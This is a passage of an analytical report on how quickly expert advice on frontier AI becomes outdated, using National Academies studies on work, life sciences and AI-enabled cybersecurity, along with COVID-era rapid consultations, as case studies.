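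The survival times from medicine do not apply to frontier AI, because AI companies replace their products. A drug, by contrast, stays the same while researchers run more trials on it, so new evidence mostly makes the old estimate more precise. A careful evaluation of GPT-5 remains true of that model, but by the time a committee publishes it, officials are asking about a different one. The 5.5 years is better read as a generous upper limit on how long findings about AI capabilities stay current.

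### Whether effects lag behind capabilities

Everything so far concerns what AI can do in tests, but governments usually care more about how it affects hospitals, jobs and schools. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit those effects more than the speed of progress in capabilities will. They accept that AI is transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they disagree with people who think a sufficiently capable system would overcome every practical obstacle.

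Drug development is their main example. AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check safety. The three authors ask whether testing itself could become faster, perhaps with more of it done in computer simulation, and which rules and institutions would have to change. An academy could spend 18 months on that question and still give useful advice, since a better model released in month 12 would not shorten the trials and, if anything, would make the advice more urgent.

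Narayanan and Kapoor made a fuller version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They held that adoption trails invention, by decades in fields where mistakes endanger lives. If they are right, the 23-fold growth calculated earlier is a very poor guide to how much a hospital will change during an academy's study.

Evidence from late 2026 supports part of this. In METR's November update, AI did badly at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor and colleagues had a similar result in their project, in which expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

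AI progress on real work inside the AI companies also looks less dramatic than progress on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google reported about real tasks, at 80% reliability. The extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, which implies a real horizon of about 12 minutes. The real horizon was also growing much more slowly than the extrapolation. The exact ratio deserves little weight, because Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours by converting one index into another, and critics have questioned the choice of index and whether some of the real tasks were possible. But the gap is so large that some of it would probably remain even after substantial corrections.

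But the finding that AI cannot yet do open-ended research is a problematic basis for advice, because it is itself a finding about capabilities. In May 2026 it was equally true that AI could not play the ARC-AGI-3 games. Kapoor and colleagues sensibly plan to repeat their tests regularly, and a committee that uses their result should expect it to go out of date.

The other problem is that some organisations adapt quickly. AI companies build the tools, use them at once, and need no regulator's permission to change how their researchers work. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is even roughly right, new capabilities had effects there within months. Criminals who use AI to break into computers don't have to wait for institutional reform either, although their victims may need years to improve their defences. So the lag argument is strong for medicine, schools and government offices, where many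 people must agree before anything changes, but weak for AI research and misuse.

*The missing quadrant* is also the founding statement of a new research organisation, which plans to measure AI's benefits and harms but had only just begun. A proper test would compare changes in adoption in particular industries with changes in capabilities over the same 18 months. Until someone does that, an academy can reasonably assume that advice on adoption lasts longer than advice on capabilities, but not that it does so in every field.

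### Which findings last

Some findings in an AI report may last much longer than others. Shojania and colleagues measured how long findings last in medicine, but nobody has done this for AI reports, so the lifetimes below are rough judgements from the evidence above.

| Kind of finding | What makes it expire | Likely lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | A new model or a better test setup | Months, sometimes weeks |
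| Risk ratings | A new model, new evidence or a revised scale | Months |
| Economic effects | Wider adoption, or new uses | One to several years |
| Institutional needs | Reform, or a change in who builds AI | Several years |
| Principles | A change in what people value | A decade or more |

Risk ratings go out of date almost as fast as the capabilities they assess. In July 2026 Anthropic put into force a policy with a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", broadly meaning that AI has doubled the pace of the company's research. By early November the company had written in its filing for a share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The same week, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's report showed the company had already met it. A committee that copied the company's rating in July would have needed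 to revise it within four months and check whether the company had rewritten the threshold in the meantime.

Economic findings last longer, but they are older when they are published because researchers need time to collect data on jobs or productivity. A committee may be reading in 2026 about the effects of tools that people used in 2024. The measurements remain correct for that period, but it would be a mistake to present them as the effects of current systems.

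Findings about institutions can hold through several generations of models. For example, the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic suggest that outside evaluators need the right to publish what they find as well as access to the company, and new models won't change that.

Principles last longest, but they can easily become too general to help. "AI should be safe" will never go out of date, but officials can't act on it. A principle is more useful when it gives a reason for a particular rule. Suppose a committee recommends that a doctor approve every AI prescription because models make too many errors. That recommendation could lose its justification as soon as the error rate drops. If the reason is that someone must answer to the patient when things go wrong, it still applies when models improve. If the committee believes both reasons, it should give them separately so that a reader two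 years later can see which one still applies.

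## Academy reports overtaken by events

Congress ordered *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* almost two years before ChatGPT came out and received it almost two years after. The National Academies published the study's meeting dates, speakers and footnotes, so outsiders can estimate when each part of the report last incorporated new evidence. The long gap between drafting and release harmed the report more than ChatGPT's arrival did.

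### How the study missed its deadline

The 2021 defence authorisation act became law on 1 January 2021. According to *CIV*, a short forum summary of Section 5105, Congress wanted the study's findings and recommendations within two years of the act's approval. The Academies missed that deadline by almost 23 months.

The study was running late before ChatGPT was released. The first outside speakers briefed the committee on 6 July 2022, 18 months into the 24 that the law allowed. The National Academies number that session as the second meeting, so the committee had formed by early summer at the latest. According to TechTarget's *Study to discover effects of business automation on jobs*, which covered the August meeting, the committee aimed to finish by July 2023, which was six months after the legal deadline.

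| Date | The study | AI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Congress orders the study | GPT-3 is OpenAI's leading language model |
| July–September 2022 | Nine of the eleven outside speakers brief the committee | |
| 30 November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 7 December 2022 | The last two speakers brief the committee | |
| January 2023 | The legal deadline passes | |
| 14 March 2023 | | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
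| 17 March 2023 | The only in-person meeting | |
| May–October 2023 | Four closed meetings on the draft | |
| December 2023 | | Google releases Gemini |
| March 2024 | | Anthropic releases Claude 3 |
| May 2024 | | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| September 2024 | | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
| October 2024 | | Anthropic releases a Claude model that can operate a computer |
| 21 November 2024 | The Academies release the report | |

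Missing the deadline probably made the report better. If the committee had finished on time, Congress would have received the report a month after ChatGPT came out, and nearly all the committee's briefings would have predated ChatGPT. July 2023 would have been close to ideal, because GPT-4 was then four months old and still among the best models. The 16 months after that added much less, because delay helps a study of a fast-moving subject only while the committee is still taking in evidence.

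The members spent little of this time together. The National Academies lists nine meetings totaling 23 scheduled hours over 15 months, seven of them on the in-person day. Members must also have read and written between meetings, so these hours are only a fraction of the work. But the sparse schedule fits Blair's complaint that volunteers' calendars slow a study down.

The longest gap was the thirteen months between the last listed meeting, on 13 October 2023, and the release. The committee was still working on its draft at that meeting. Outside review, revision and editing all had to happen in the months that followed, though the public record doesn't show how long each took. The study also seems to have lost one of its three staff members, since the National Academies list its programme officer only until the end of 2023.

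### When the evidence stopped

The report has no single evidence cut-off. When it came out, its newest evidence ranged from three months to six years old, depending on the subject.

| Subject | Newest evidence | Age at release |
|---|---|---|
| Outside speakers | 7 December 2022 | 23 months |
| US unemployment | April 2023 | 19 months |
| What AI models can do | Mostly July and August 2023 | About 15 months |
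| Models that the conclusion names | Gemini, December 2023 | 11 months |
| Productivity statistics | May to August 2024 | 3 to 6 months |
| Main survey figure for firms' AI use | 2016–2018 | About 6 years |

In the technology chapter, the National Academies call GPT-4 one of the most capable language models "as of July 2023" and say that Google is still developing Gemini. The conclusion, however, includes both among systems that companies had released "just over the past year". GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Gemini in December, so that sentence most likely dates from the winter of 2023–24. The National Academies evidently updated the conclusion but not the technology chapter.

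Other details went out of date before the report was published. The National Academies reported that California had allowed Waymo and Cruise to run driverless taxis around the clock in San Francisco from August 2023. California suspended Cruise's permits that October, less than two weeks after the committee's last listed meeting. The report came out 13 months after the suspension, but the passage doesn't mention it. In the productivity chapter, the National Academies praised OpenAI's marketplace for ChatGPT plugins, which "already boasts hundreds of applications", though OpenAI had shut the plugins down in April 2024.

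None of these slips matters much for policy, but together they show how the text was revised in the final year. Somebody looked up productivity data on 1 August 2024, so the text could still be changed then. The updates went to economic statistics that had changed little, and mostly missed the large changes in the technology.

At a four-month doubling time, METR's measure of AI capability would grow about 13-fold in the 15 months between August 2023 and the report's release. Two launches in the last ten weeks of that period matter especially for a report about work. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering, which bears directly on the committee's finding that AI systems fail to reason correctly. Anthropic's October model could move a cursor, click and type, so it could in principle use the same office software as an employee. No review process of normal length could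 have covered these two models, but the committee could have covered those of late 2023 and early 2024 if someone had been responsible for keeping that chapter current.

### What ChatGPT overtook

The question still applied because Congress had asked about the "current and future impact" of AI on the US workforce across sectors, without naming a specific technology. If it had asked about robots or driverless trucks, which worried many people at the time, the committee would have needed permission to change its task.

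The National Academies' appendix lists eleven speakers at the hearings, including people from Anthropic, Google and several universities. Nine spoke before ChatGPT was released, the other two spoke a week after, and all eleven spoke before the release of GPT-4.

Still, much of what the speakers said was about automation in general. At the August 2022 meeting, TechTarget reports, Sebastian Thrun of the online-learning company Udacity argued that farming once employed about 80% of people and now employs under 2%, without leaving everyone else jobless. Laura Tyson, an economist on the committee, replied that businesses automate to cut labour costs and that it was unclear what the new jobs would be. Chatbots don't settle that argument. James Manyika of Google estimated that machines could already do around a third of the work in about 60% of occupations. His estimate was more likely to become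 outdated, because it depended on what machines could do in 2022.

The committee wrote its draft after ChatGPT's release, and the draft is mostly about language models. The members met in person three days after GPT-4 came out, and at least one of them, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, knew the model well. The technology chapter cites a study he co-wrote of GPT-4 on medical questions, and takes many of its examples from early experiments by Microsoft researchers. So the committee kept up partly because it had a member from a company with early access to the model. However, the front matter refers readers to a disclosure of an "unavoidable conflict of interest" on the committee. A stricter rule against company employees would have made the committee more independent but probably less up to date.

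The Academies also brought back some of the early speakers. Jack Clark of Anthropic, Fred Oswald of Rice University and Nikolas Zolas of the Census Bureau all reviewed the draft, according to the National Academies, and the economist Daron Acemoglu helped oversee the review. This was an easy way to let people who had briefed the committee in 2022 correct anything that had changed, but it meant that fewer of the reviewers were new to the committee's work.

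### Which findings hold in late 2026

The committee reached eleven main findings. The verdicts below are judgements based on the evidence about AI progress in the previous section and on the newer sources discussed here.

| Finding, in brief | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. AI is a general-purpose technology with an uncertain course | Holds, but the examples are badly out of date |
| 2. AI systems invent facts, show bias and make reasoning errors | Still true, but a poor guide to how well they reason |
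| 3. Major further advances are highly likely | Confirmed |
| 4. AI could raise productivity significantly | Open, since the forecast covers a decade |
| 5. The full benefits require new skills and new ways of organising work | Holds |
| 6. Effects on jobs depend on society and politics as well as on AI | Holds, but the job-market figures need replacing |
| 7. AI can help workers or displace them | Holds |
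| 8. Productivity gains may not reach most people's wages | Holds as a warning from history |
| 9. AI will change what people need to learn and how they learn it | Holds, in very general terms |
| 10. Governments need better measurement of AI's effects on work | Holds |
| 11. Worries about AI's risks will affect how fast it spreads | Holds |

No finding has turned out to be false, but several are so cautious that it's hard to imagine what would have refuted them. Work Shift's *Ensuring That AI Helps Workers*, a news report from the time of the release, noted the "measured, often passive tone" and said the committee could have been more active in its recommendations. The committee's concluding chapter mostly offered "opportunities" for government. Such wording lasts well, but it gives officials little help in deciding what to do first.

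The statements that support the findings have aged more visibly than the findings themselves. The committee wrote that getting language models to use tools correctly had "proven to be a surprisingly hard technical problem". By early 2026, AI agents were using tools to complete software tasks that take people several hours. The abilities listed to illustrate Finding 1 include writing poetry and passing a high-school maths exam. Finding 2 is still literally true, but AI scores on reasoning tests have risen greatly since the report came out. Anyone who cites that finding today to argue that AI can't be trusted with reasoning needs newer evidence.

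The National Academies' workforce chapter opens by describing the industrialised world as "awash in jobs", citing a US unemployment rate of 3.5% from April 2023 and forecasts of slow population growth. The chapter uses both to argue that mass unemployment is unlikely, but they deserve very different weight because the population forecasts are good for decades, while an unemployment rate can change in a few months.

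In the summary, the National Academies committee says AI is unlikely to outperform people in nearly every field in the near future, citing AI's limitations, demographic trends, and the chance that new kinds of work will appear. AI had not done so by late 2026, so the judgement hasn't failed. But the argument from AI's limitations is much weaker than it was, and nobody knows how the same ten members would judge the scenario now, so it would be wrong to cite the sentence as current expert opinion. The committee also urged the government to plan for more extreme cases, including AI that could do most of the tasks people do at work.

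The productivity chapter has lasted best, because much of it describes a method. It starts with Hulten's theorem, which gives a first estimate of a technology's effect on the whole economy by multiplying the share of the economy it touches by the average gain there. In the National Academies' example, language models affect 50% of tasks and make them 20% more productive, so overall productivity rises by 10%. If that takes ten years, the gain is about 1% a year. The committee then lists six factors that could raise or lower the estimate. One is bottlenecks. If a factory process has 1,000 steps in sequence, speeding up 999 of them may not increase output at all.

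A reader in 2026 can put new numbers into this method. If AI now affected 60% of tasks and improved them by 30% (invented figures), the first estimate would become 18%. Readers can't update the committee's headline forecast this way. The committee cited estimates that annual productivity growth might double from 1.4% to 3% or more over the coming decade, but it gave no calculation to rerun. The summary also gives almost the same numbers for GDP growth, which is a different quantity.

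### The call to track AI's effects as they happen

The committee's most prominent message was that the country needs to track AI's effects on work almost as they happen. The Academies' press release made this its headline, *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments* (Blatt, 2024). This is a sensible response to slow advice, because a committee that can't predict what AI will do next can still ask for better ways to measure its effects.

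The National Academies suggested combining official surveys, which represent the whole economy but take a long time, with data from companies such as LinkedIn, Indeed and the payroll firm ADP, which is fresh but may not be representative. They also proposed adding regular questions about AI to a Census Bureau survey that covers 200,000 businesses every two weeks. They imagined a frequent "task report" to go with the monthly jobs report, showing which tasks people and machines were doing, and suggested a nonprofit with a government charter to manage the sharing of private data.

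Some members had a professional interest in the use of this data. Nela Richardson worked for ADP, and co-chair Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford lab that helps ADP publish its employment report. Readers should know about these links, although both members knew better than most people what the data could do, and the case for using it doesn't depend on their word.

Part of the proposal was already under way. The Census Bureau began publishing frequent figures on firms' use of AI in October 2023, more than a year before the report's release. It published results from a second, more detailed set of questions in April 2026. These surveys show how many firms use AI, and they improve on the report's main figure of 3.2% for 2016–2018.

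Measuring what AI does to workers is much harder, and the committee's complaint about it still stands. Potok (2024) found that, as of 2023, federal statistical agencies had received no money specifically for standard measures of AI's effects on the workforce. In September 2025, Rinehart, Orrell and colleagues (2025) still saw "little data and evidence" about how AI was changing work, in their introduction to *New Approaches to Characterize Industries*. Brynjolfsson was one of its four authors, so this is partly him repeating his own point.

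Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (August 2026) points out that AI's effect on unemployment is difficult to isolate because recessions, natural disasters and the seasons also affect the figures. The monthly household survey is also hard to break down far enough to follow a single occupation. The paper's example is computer programmers, who are among the workers the committee expected AI to affect most.

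Politicians have meanwhile started asking the question again. The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, a 2025 bill, has a section on data access and studies. A House bill from December 2025 would order three federal departments to study AI's effects on the workforce. It would require an interim report within six months, a final report within a year, and an update three years later, according to congress.wiki's *Workforce of the Future Act of 2025* (2025). In May 2026, a task force with two senators among its co-chairs published SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026). The task force is a partnership between a policy nonprofit and NVIDIA, a chipmaker with a large financial stake in how AI spreads.

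This renewed demand could mean that people consider the Academies' answer out of date, or that they never read it. The House bill's timetable suggests that its author wanted to avoid another four-year wait.

### The life sciences study

The second case involves a finding about what AI could not yet do. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Defense Department to commission a National Academies study of AI and biological risks. The Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* about 16 months later, in March 2025. President Trump had revoked the order that January, before scientific advances overtook the study.

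The committee examined AI biological tools, models that work with data such as protein structures or DNA sequences. It concluded that these tools could help design single molecules, including toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch. One important obstacle was a shortage of suitable training data.

In September 2025, six months after the release, researchers from the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that they had used AI to design complete virus genomes. Some of the designs produced working viruses in the laboratory. These viruses infect bacteria, not people. The researchers used a well-studied natural virus with a very small genome as their template.

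Whether this refutes the committee depends on how broadly one reads its conclusion. Anyone who took it to mean that AI can't design a working virus was out of date within six months. The experiment is much weaker evidence about viruses that infect people, which are usually more complicated and were the main security worry. It also began from a template, so a defender of the report could argue that the design was not really from scratch. That defence is reasonable, but it depends on the words "from scratch", which a busy official would probably skip.

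The study's advice has held up better than its description of the tools. The committee wanted the government to keep watching for new data and new abilities that would change the risk, and such monitoring should catch a result like this. If the committee had told the government to relax because the tools were too weak, the same experiment would have removed the main reason for its advice.

### Reports from before ChatGPT

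The future-of-work study itself replaced an overtaken report, the 2017 study of information technology and the workforce. The National Academies later admitted that the 2017 study "did not grasp the full trajectory of AI's progress". Language models arrived faster than the earlier committee expected, but fully driverless cars took longer, which shows that slower-than-expected progress can also make a report outdated.

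An academic forecast from the same year went wrong in the second way. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne classed 47% of US employment as at high risk of automation, and put the probability at 97% or more for accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation. Employment in that group grew by 19% over the next seven years, according to the National Academies. The 2025 committee used this example to explain why it wouldn't forecast total job losses. That is a fair reason to be wary of precise predictions, but one failed forecast about older technology is weak evidence about what much more capable systems will do.

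The 2017 advice on measurement became dated because the situation improved. That committee warned that people studying AI and automation were "flying blind" for lack of data, and the National Academies later described enormous progress in the data available.

Two academy reports from 2022 came out only months before ChatGPT. The US National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* dealt with the ethical and social consequences of computing research, and the Council of Canadian Academies' *Leaps and Boundaries* covered the use of AI in science and engineering. The Canadian report dates faster, because a survey of what AI can contribute to science has to be redone as the tools improve, whereas advice on how researchers should think about harm doesn't depend much on which model is best. Both reports appeared before hundreds of millions of people had used a chatbot, so government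 readers now bring quite different questions to them.

### How to spot an overtaken report

The publisher is unlikely to point out that a report has aged. Kearney (2026), in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, an article on the Academies' website from September 2026, lists the future-of-work and life sciences studies among their recent contributions without any warning about age. Ways of keeping a report current exist, but until academies use them, readers have to check for themselves. Most of these checks take only a few minutes:

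- Ignore the year on the cover. The future-of-work report carries the year 2025, came out in 2024 and describes the AI of 2023.
- Search for the newest AI model in the text and look up its release date. This usually gives a better estimate of the cut-off than the footnotes, because staff may have opened an old web page again just before publication.
- Look in the appendix for the date of the last outside speaker, and on the project's web page for the last committee meeting. A gap of a year or more before release is a bad sign.
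- Compare what different chapters have to say about the same product. If one describes it as unfinished and another as released, somebody has updated the report unevenly.
- Check whether the products and companies it describes in the present tense still exist.
- Find out whether the law, order or programme behind the request is still in force.

Old examples don't prove that the advice is wrong. It is more important to search for words such as "currently", "not yet" and "anytime soon", and check whether a recommendation depends on them. The future-of-work committee, for instance, expected AI to help plumbers and electricians because robots wouldn't be able to do most of their physical work "anytime soon". Anyone basing a training programme on that advice should first find out what robots can do now. The committee's request for better job data would make sense whether or not robots had improved.

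## Rapid consultations, workshop proceedings and position papers

The future-of-work report's evidence on what AI models could do was about 15 months old when the report came out. The newest source in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* was 22 days old when the National Academies released the document on 24 June 2026. If METR's measure of AI capability doubles every four months, it grows by only about 13% in 22 days. Quick formats can therefore largely solve the problem of stale evidence, but they usually lack a recommendation from the academy itself and draw on the judgement of far fewer people.

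| | Rapid expert consultation | Workshop proceedings | Position paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | A few named experts | A writer who records what the speakers said | Academy leaders, or a group they convene |
| Review | Outside experts, before release | Outside experts, before release | Depends on who publishes it |
| Time to release | As little as three days in 2020, at least 68 days in 2026 | No set time | No set time |
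| Policy recommendations | None | Only from individual speakers | Allowed |
| Whose view it is | The authors' | Each speaker's own | The signatories' |

For the first two formats, the entries on recommendations and viewpoint follow the definitions that the National Academies print with their publications. The last column describes common practice. According to the National Academy of Engineering, workshop summaries must pass review, just as studies do.

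### Pandemic questions answered in days

The National Academies relied heavily on rapid consultations at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The White House science office and the Department of Health and Human Services had asked for help, and the three academy presidents set up a standing committee on infectious diseases that could handle a series of questions. It first met on 11 March 2020. Its first consultation, on severe illness in young adults, is dated 14 March. *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases Provides Rapid Response to Government* (Kearney, 2020) lists ten more by 8 April, including three from that day.

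In the preface to the National Academies' *Rapid Expert Consultations on the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), committee chair Harvey Fineberg described how the consultations were produced. The committee and its sponsors drew up a list of questions together. Committee members and other experts wrote the answers with the staff, and the Report Review Committee, which also oversees the review of consensus studies, ran an accelerated review. Officials could also consult by telephone. Fineberg credited staff who worked "literally day and night", a pace that no institution can sustain for long.

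Some of these papers were very short. The National Academies' *Rapid Expert Consultation on the Possibility of Bioaerosol Spread of SARS-CoV-2* (2020) is a three-page letter in which Fineberg answered a White House question about whether people could spread the virus just by talking. Staff searched the literature, another committee member and one outside expert contributed, and two reviewers approved the text. Fineberg wrote that the research was limited but consistent with infected people releasing the virus through normal breathing.

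The consultation on masks shows more clearly what the format can and can't do. *Rapid Expert Consultation on the Effectiveness of Fabric Masks* (Besser and Fischhoff, 2020), dated 8 April 2020, considers whether homemade masks protect others when the wearer is infected but has no symptoms. It excludes medical masks and, for the most part, protection of the wearer.

Even on this narrow question, Besser and Fischhoff found no studies of people wearing homemade masks in everyday life, so they had to rely mostly on laboratory tests, which disagreed. In one test, a mask made from four layers of handkerchief fabric stopped 0.7% of very small particles. Sixteen layers stopped 63%, but breathing through them was so hard that some wearers would have passed out. In another test, household fabrics stopped between 10% and 60%. Besser and Fischhoff concluded that masks might reduce the spread of larger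 droplets, that there was little evidence about the smallest ones, and that nobody could yet assess the overall benefit. They then listed the research that would settle the question.

This was an honest answer, but it gave the White House little help with its decision. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had already recommended face coverings, and the paper neither supported nor opposed that advice. A rapid consultation can only be as informative as the existing research. For frontier AI, that research is often a few months of tests on models that companies are about to replace.

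An inconclusive answer is also easy to misread. CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, covered the paper under the headline *Data do not back cloth masks to limit COVID-19, experts say*. The headline was defensible, but a hurried reader would probably take it to mean that masks don't work, when the experts had found that nobody knew whether they did. The centre's director, Michael Osterholm, had contributed to the consultation, and on the day it came out he said on his podcast that cloth masks would do little, if anything, to limit the disease. He was entitled to his opinion, but in such a small group, one contributor's public statements can affect how people read the joint text.

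Fineberg called each consultation a "snapshot", and this one went out of date. In a later scientific brief, *Community Use of Cloth Masks to Control the Spread of SARS-CoV-2*, the CDC was much more positive and said universal masking could help avert future lockdowns. The consultation was still circulating eight weeks after its release, when it was among the papers available for a meeting of the British government's scientific advisers, though they didn't discuss it, according to the government's page for *Rapid expert consultation on the effectiveness of fabric masks* (2020).

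The standing committee replaced its earlier answers to some questions. For instance, it wrote about the virus's survival and incubation on 15 March and returned to both on 27 March. The same practice would suit frontier AI well, since a short paper that nobody updates eventually misleads people, just as a long one does.

### Private money for quick advice

In April 2025, the National Academy of Sciences announced a $20 million gift from the family of Philip Needleman to support two programmes (National Academies, *NAS Receives $20 Million Gift from Family of Philip Needleman*, 2025). One is Frontiers of Science, which has held meetings for promising young scientists since 1989. The other is a new initiative for rapid advice, which builds on work done during the pandemic. The announcement doesn't specify how much of the gift is for rapid advice.

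The National Academies' *Rapid Response to Emerging Science, Engineering, and Medicine Challenges* sets the initiative a target of advising on urgent questions within "weeks to a few months". The initiative's lead, Lisa Brown, was one of the senior staff behind the pandemic consultations, so it has kept some of the experience from 2020.

The gift's main advantage is that work can start without a government contract, which often takes longer to arrange than the initiative allows for the whole project. The Academies can also choose a subject before any official asks about it.

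But when the Academies choose the subject and pay for the work themselves, there may be nobody waiting for the result. In 2020, by contrast, Fineberg addressed his letters to a named official who had asked the question and had to act on the answer. The initiative is still looking for more sponsors, and for frontier AI it would benefit from some who have a decision to make.

Read literally, Section 15, the federal law on academy committees, also doesn't cover work that a family fund pays for, so the public depends on the Academies' own rules to keep people with a financial interest out of that work.

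### How long the cybersecurity paper took

The June 2026 paper on AI and cybersecurity is the best test so far of whether this approach works for frontier AI. The National Academies' project page gives its release date but no start date, though the paper's references help narrow that down. They list access dates of 17 April 2026 for two web pages, 4 May for 12 more, and late May for a handful. The newest dated source is a news story from 2 June.

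| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts access to it |
| 17 April | Earliest date on which someone consulted a cited web page |
| 20–21 April | The Academies hold a separate event on AI security |
| 2 June | Date of the newest source |
| 22 June | Allied cybersecurity agencies issue a joint warning |
| 24 June | The Academies release the consultation |

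The work therefore took at least 68 days. It probably took longer, because someone must have chosen the subject and found the authors before anyone looked up sources, but the total plausibly fits the target of a few months. A consensus study that started in April 2026 and took the usual minimum of 18 months would come out in October 2027.

The subject changed while the authors were writing. In April, Anthropic said that its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (June 2026). The company gave the model only to selected organisations at first. Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University, one of the consultation's authors, said in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* that this happened "right while we were developing" the paper. The paper cites Anthropic's programme for sharing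 the model with defenders and the June news that the company planned to expand access to more than 15 countries.

Two days before the release, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that they expected frontier models to exceed what industry was prepared for. They wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Although the Academies worked fast, the agencies had published first, and anyone who followed the news already knew that AI was making attacks easier.

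The consultation was still useful because its authors had less reason to exaggerate than others issuing warnings. Anthropic sells the models, and security agencies tend to gain money and powers when people feel threatened. The Academies' three authors declared no competing interests, and other experts checked their work. They also had room to explain why the danger was growing, while the agencies' statement was mainly a call to action.

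Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports the agencies' warning that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. If they are right, the consultation can go out of date just as quickly. Bliss seems to agree, since she told ASU News that AI now needs continuous rapid assessment alongside longer studies.

### What the three authors argued

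The Academies' project page lists eight questions, covering AI as a tool for attack, a tool for defence and a target of attack, as well as staffing, research funding and national strategy. This task was much broader than the narrow topics that suit a rapid consultation, which probably helps explain why it took months when some of the pandemic letters took days.

An attacker has to find only one weakness, while a defender has to protect everything. The National Academies paper's central argument is that AI makes this imbalance worse in the near term because it can compress an attacker's work into fewer and faster steps. An AI agent can study a target, look for flaws and write convincing messages to employees, with little need for human expertise. The paper cites a security company's report on a case involving a single operator, two AI platforms and nine government agencies.

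Defence is harder to speed up. Finding a flaw may take minutes, but a hospital that installs a hasty fix could shut down equipment it needs. Staff have to check alerts, coordinate with other teams and keep services running during repairs. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan emphasise the same lag between capability and organisational change, but here the organisations that lag are the ones society needs to protect.

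The executive summary from the National Academies expects defenders to benefit in the longer term. Defenders can see their own systems from the inside, so an AI that continuously searches for flaws and repairs them would have information that attackers lack. The summary presents this as a possible lasting advantage, but only with sustained investment. It compares the present to the late 1990s, when people connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them.

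The authors also found no widely accepted way to measure how well AI systems attack or defend computers, so governments can't easily tell how far the balance between attack and defense has shifted. They expected restrictions on access to the strongest models, or on exports of the chips that run them, to delay the problem but not solve it, because similar abilities will eventually spread through models anyone can download.

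The argument about speed should stay valid longest, because it depends on how organisations work. The claim about the near term is harder to use, because an agency planning its budget needs to know whether "near term" means one year or ten, and the authors give no date for when defenders might catch up. When ASU News asked Bliss how long it would take, she replied that it depended on coordination, incentives and investment. That is reasonable, but it means almost no sequence of events would prove the forecast wrong.

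The paper also shows how much a quick format depends on a small circle of experts. All three authors come from the technical side of the field. Five outside specialists reviewed the draft, but the National Academies note that they neither endorsed the conclusions nor saw the final version. At least two of these reviewers had co-written work that the paper cites, and Dawn Song of Berkeley, one of the experts who advised the authors, had co-written at least two of the cited sources. This is not improper, and it is hard to avoid in a specialised field, but experts who read and cite each other may share the same blind spots. A larger committee might have included an economist to test the claims about incentives, or someone who runs computer systems in a hospital.

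The references in the National Academies paper also reflect how quickly it was written. Of the 45 sources, 12 are preprints, four are news stories, and the rest include company web pages. A committee with 18 months could have relied more on settled evidence, but most of that evidence would have described older models.

### What an official could do with it

The paper keeps to the letter of the ban on formal findings, recommendations and policy advice by listing five "key takeaways", though some of these come close to advice. Its concluding remarks end with "Acting responsibly, but acting, is the only viable path". That sentence is hard to read as anything other than a recommendation, but it doesn't give officials any specific action to take.

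An official deciding whether the government should ask AI companies to delay the general release of models like Mythos would learn from the consultation that a delay may help but won't last, and that the time is only valuable if defenders use it. That is enough to reject both the view that access limits are pointless and the view that they are sufficient. But the authors don't say how many months a delay would gain, what it would cost, or which organisations should get the model first. The official would have to look elsewhere for those answers, perhaps starting with the Government Accountability Office's report on the same subject.

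The paper is more useful for deciding what to find out. If nobody can reliably measure AI's ability to attack computers, funding better measurement is an obvious early step, and an official could start without waiting for a formal recommendation. The paper could also help a legislative office draft questions for a longer study, or serve as a reliable briefing for a minister before a meeting with an AI company.

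A rapid consultation is much weaker in a public argument. An official who cites it as the position of the National Academies would be wrong, and an opponent could easily show that. The mistake is common. In *Balancing AI Cybersecurity Risks and Defensive Opportunities in Laboratory Operations*, Michelle Gaulin made a mild version of it when she described the consultation to laboratory managers as a National Academies report. In 2020, a news story republished by the Pulitzer Center credited the National Academy of Sciences with giving "a boost" to the idea of airborne spread, although the letter came from Fineberg.

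Journalists who attributed the pandemic consultations to the National Academies in 2020 had a better excuse, because the Academies then placed responsibility for them on "the authors and the National Academies". For the 2026 paper, the Academies placed responsibility entirely on the individual authors and described their own part as running the review and the editing, though their name is still on the cover. This makes sense for the Academies, since it protects them if the three authors turn out to be wrong about a fast-moving subject, but it gives policymakers less to rely on.

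Australia's learned academies used a similar format much earlier in the history of chatbots. Their rapid report on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) is dated 24 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release and ten days after GPT-4's. The government published it on 1 June, more than two months later. The report had to cover opportunities and risks over the next two, five and ten years. In March 2023 nobody had data on how people would use these systems even in the following year, so the longer forecasts could only be informed guesses. The academies worked impressively fast, but such an early report on a new technology mostly gives a government experts' expectations.

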